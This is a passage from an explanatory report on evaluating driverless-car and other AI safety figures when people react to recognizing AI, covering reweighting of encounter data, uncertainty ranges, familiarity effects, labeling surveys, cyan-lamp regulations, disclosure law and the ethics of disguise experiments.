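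| Type | Observed encounters | Observed harms | Harms per million | Target share | Contribution to target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19 million | 19 | 1 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Close | 1 million | 20 | 20 | 10% | 2.00 |
| All | 20 million | 39 | 1.95 | 100% | 2.90 |

Each harm in a close encounter counts 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 times, and each harm in an ordinary one counts 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95 times. This correction raises the rate from 1.95 to 2.90 because people's caution had halved the share of close encounters.

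The corrected figure is less precise than the original because it relies on half as many close encounters, each counted twice. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.3 to 2.6 for the recorded rate and 1.9 to 3.9 for the corrected one. The corrected interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the target shares, which the evaluator has to estimate, for example from what the taxis' own sensors record around nearby human-driven cars.

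### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

Reweighting works only if recognition doesn't change the risk within a type of encounter and every type of encounter in the target mix appears in the data. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. The true figure is the rate the service would have if people treated its cars like human-driven ones.

| What happens | Corrected figure | True figure |
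|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Drivers close to a recognizable taxi watch it more carefully, so close encounters cause 12 harms per million instead of 20 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| People film the taxis, so ordinary encounters cause 1.5 harms per million instead of 1 | 3.35 | 2.90 |
| In the target mix, 1% of encounters are hostile and cause 200 harms per million, but the data include none | 2.90 | 4.89 |

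In the second row, the recorded rate would be 1.55, so the correction moves it less than halfway to the true rate. Narrower types help because if "close" covers everything from a tight merge to a near collision, recognition could shift encounters from one end of that range to the other without changing the number of close ones. Sorting by gap and closing speed would reveal much of this shift, but not whether drivers were paying more attention. The evaluator needs the label experiment to test that, by comparing what drivers do after the same kind of cut-in with and without the sign.

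Situations missing from the data are more dangerous than underrepresented ones because the evaluator can't detect them from the data alone. If a delivery company leaves a city where people attack its robots, it collects no further data on how they perform there, and weighting the data it has can't replace what is missing. The evaluator can test those situations on a closed course or state that her safety figure excludes them.

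A situation that appears only a few times is almost as bad. Suppose the taxis had 2,000 hostile encounters, and such encounters cause 200 harms per million. The expected number of harms is 0.4, so there is about a 67% chance that the record contains none. In that case, the observed harm rate for hostile encounters would be zero, and reweighting would give 2.89 instead of 4.89.

### Reporting a range

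Often nobody has measured the reaction, so a single corrected figure would overstate what is known. The evaluator can instead calculate the rate under the lowest and highest plausible assumptions about the reaction.

For the taxi service, suppose she thinks close encounters make up between 8% and 12% of the target mix. She also thinks that, if people treated the taxis like human-driven cars, the risk in those encounters could be anywhere from 20% lower to 25% higher than observed. The two ends of the range are then

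0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 16 = 2.20

0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 25 = 3.88

If human drivers on those roads have a rate of 5 harms per million, the taxis appear safer under every assumption. If the human rate is 3, the evaluator cannot tell from the data whether the taxis are safer, even before adding the uncertainty from the small number of harms.

The evaluator can also report how strong the reaction would have to be to reverse the conclusion, as the earlier calculation did for caution around Waymo's cars. With a human rate of 4, the taxis would lose their advantage only if close encounters made up about 16% of the target mix, more than three times the observed share. This is often more persuasive than a range because readers who distrust the evaluator's assumptions can judge whether a reaction that large is believable.

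### How reactions change with familiarity

A measurement from a system's first months can go out of date even if the software stays the same. As the novelty fades, people could become less cautious around the system and film it less. They also learn its limits, and some will exploit them. Jenness and colleagues suggest that illegal passing or active avoidance could appear as automated cars become common, although they observed neither.

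Annual measurements at the same places would show whether behavior was changing, but not why. Suppose a driverless car service starts in a city in 2026, and drivers cut in front of its cars as often as in front of human-driven ones. By 2028, the cut-in rate is 3 percentage points higher for the driverless cars than for human-driven ones. Drivers may have learned that the driverless cars yield, or the company may have changed how its cars drive.

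A second city where the same service starts in 2028, with the same software, can help separate these explanations. If the difference there is also 3 points in the first year, the new software is the more likely cause. If the difference starts at zero, as it did in the first city, drivers' experience with the cars is the more likely cause, and the difference should grow as drivers in the second city get used to them. A result in between would suggest that both matter.

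Two cities would not be enough, because people differ from place to place, as the hidden-driver tests showed, and drivers in the second city may already have learned about the cars from videos or visits. With several cities and different start dates, the evaluator could compare places by how long people had lived with the cars as well as by calendar year. Detecting a difference of 3 points each year would take about 4,060 lane entries per city per year, which is realistic for a fleet that already records the traffic around it.

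It would also help to drive the same test car in the same way every year, with and without its sign, so that no software update could explain a change in drivers' reactions. Repeating the Maryland study would give an unusually good comparison, because the original captured drivers' first reactions.

The calculation also changes as the share of AI systems grows. Suppose human drivers' reactions to driverless cars add 1 harm per million encounters between the two. If 5% of cars are driverless and traffic mixes evenly, 95% of a driverless car's encounters with other cars are with human drivers, so their reactions add 0.95 harms per million encounters with cars of either kind. If 60% are driverless, they add only 0.4. Pedestrians remain human, though, and each has more chances to learn how the cars behave.

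Human drivers may also start to drive differently around each other. In Tennant and colleagues' British survey, discussed below, 72% agreed that if enough self-driving cars stick to the rules, human drivers should have to do so too. If human driving did change, a human benchmark from 2024 would be a poor comparison for a driverless car in 2030, so the evaluator should measure the human rate again for each comparison.

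### Should people be able to tell?

The dispute over marking driverless cars is partly about who gets to know that an experiment is going on. In late 2021, Tennant and colleagues, a team led by University College London, asked 4,860 people in Britain about self-driving vehicles. They found that 86% wanted it to be clear when a vehicle is driving itself. Respondents had reason to care, since 55% said they would be uncomfortable sharing the road with one. The team recruited respondents from online panels and warns against generalizing too simply to the whole population, but the 86% majority is so large that it is unlikely to disappear in a better sample.

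The experts were divided, and 46% favored clear identification. The report on the British survey also states that 61% of the experts rejected it, which cannot be right if 46% favored it. HERE puts the share who disagreed at almost a third. The experts' reluctance may come partly from fear that self-driving cars would be exploited, since Tennant and colleagues found that clear majorities of the experts expected other road users to cause problems for self-driving cars that drive cautiously.

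The survey asked respondents whether they wanted the cars to be identifiable, but not whether they would still want this if it led to more crashes. It also found that 77% wanted the cars to drive more cautiously than humans. In one analysis of the Delft simulator experiment, drivers accepted the smallest gaps in front of cars that were both identifiable and cautious, so the public may be asking for the combination that other drivers are most likely to exploit.

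The case for marking the cars rests on consent and fair warning. Stilgoe's *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions* describes developers as using roads as their laboratories. HERE includes consent among the arguments for labels, along with the chance for drivers to respond to a car that behaves differently or to give it more room. A label does give people a chance to keep away, but it doesn't really obtain their consent, because anyone who sees it on a freeway is already part of the test.

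Keeping away from labeled vehicles would also bias the data. Stilgoe, who led the British project, says in Space Daily's *UK public want self-driving cars to be labelled* (2022) that some developers worry people will be confused by labeled vehicles or take advantage of them. HERE adds that labels could imply that other drivers, not the manufacturer, are responsible for avoiding a crash.

The risk of biasing the data is a weak reason to leave driverless cars unlabeled. An evaluator can measure a label's effect and correct for it, at least roughly, but a warning is useless after a crash. Many driverless cars are also recognizable without a label, so leaving it off would not remove the bias. The risk that people will exploit labeled cars is a better objection because it could lead to injuries. Testing whether labels increase dangerous encounters would settle it.

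### What current rules allow

American rules may soon make such a test easier. On October 23, 2026, NHTSA announced its proposal for optional cyan lamps, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), and took comments until November 25. Potter explains in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the lamps would light up only when the car is driving itself and nobody is expected to watch the road.

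If NHTSA adopts the proposal, a company could fit the lamps to a randomly chosen half of its cars. Both halves would run the same software on the same streets, and nobody would be deceived. The test would be most informative on cars that otherwise look ordinary, because people might already recognize a self-driving car by a large sensor on its roof.

The company would have to compare cut-ins or near misses, because crashes are too rare. At the rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles in the independent Waymo study, the company would need about 340 million miles with the lamps and another 340 million without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in crashes. Waymo had driven a total of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

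The EU and the UK apply United Nations vehicle regulations, and the UN rules on these lamps are unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs, technical specifications drafted in June 2026 would make front and rear lamps mandatory, but a working draft from September sets requirements for lamps only if a car has them, and tentatively leaves countries free to prohibit them. GlobalAutoRegs also summarizes a proposal submitted in September, which argues that the lamps would improve social acceptance, help with traffic enforcement and let emergency vehicles pass more smoothly.

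If a rule required or banned the lamps, researchers could no longer compare driverless cars with and without them under the same rule. They could still compare the same roads before and after the rule took effect, with human-driven cars as a control. Disguising a human-driven car as driverless would be harder, because the June specifications would allow the lamps to light only in fully automated mode and forbid manual switching. An experiment like the one in Maryland would need an exemption or a different kind of sign. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 controls which vehicles companies may market as self-driving, but does not itself require an exterior mark.

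Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The UK has no equivalent general duty, although its consumer law forbids misleading customers. In the United States, such duties come mostly from state law. California forbids companies from using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It also has a separate disclosure law for companion chatbots.

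These laws make it hard to repeat the 2019 sales experiment on a real online service, because some customers would have to deal with an undisclosed bot. An evaluator can still vary the wording or prominence of the notice, as long as every version meets the legal minimum. The AI Act also exempts systems that researchers build and use solely for scientific research, so laboratory studies remain possible. Evaluators could also present human workers as AI, as in the three-player bargaining game. Article 50 doesn't cover that disguise, but consumer law and research ethics still apply.

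### The ethics of disguise

A disguise experiment can put people at risk even when the disguised system is safe. Judging by the rate for the unsigned car, the signs in Maryland caused nearly 700 additional long glances away from traffic by people who had not agreed to take part. An ethics board had approved the study, and knowing how drivers react to such cars could well be worth that risk. But an evaluator should take the risk into account when deciding how many trips to run.

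Hiding an AI from people is usually harder to justify than making a human-driven car look self-driving, because it takes away information they might have used to protect themselves. Someone who confides in a chatbot that she thinks is a person has lost something even if its advice is good. Researchers can explain the deception to paid participants afterward and let them withdraw their data, but they can't do this for drivers who have already gone home. This is a good reason to run disguise experiments on volunteers where possible, and never on people seeking help in a crisis.

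Marking places instead of cars could give people some warning without revealing which car is driverless. After a talk by Stilgoe in Vienna, the audience discussed whether authorities should label zones of experimentation to warn bystanders of the risk (BOKU, 2019). Researchers could vary the signs on individual cars inside such a zone. People who knew they were in the zone might take more care around every car, so researchers could measure how much a car's sign changes behavior there, but not how people would behave on an ordinary street.
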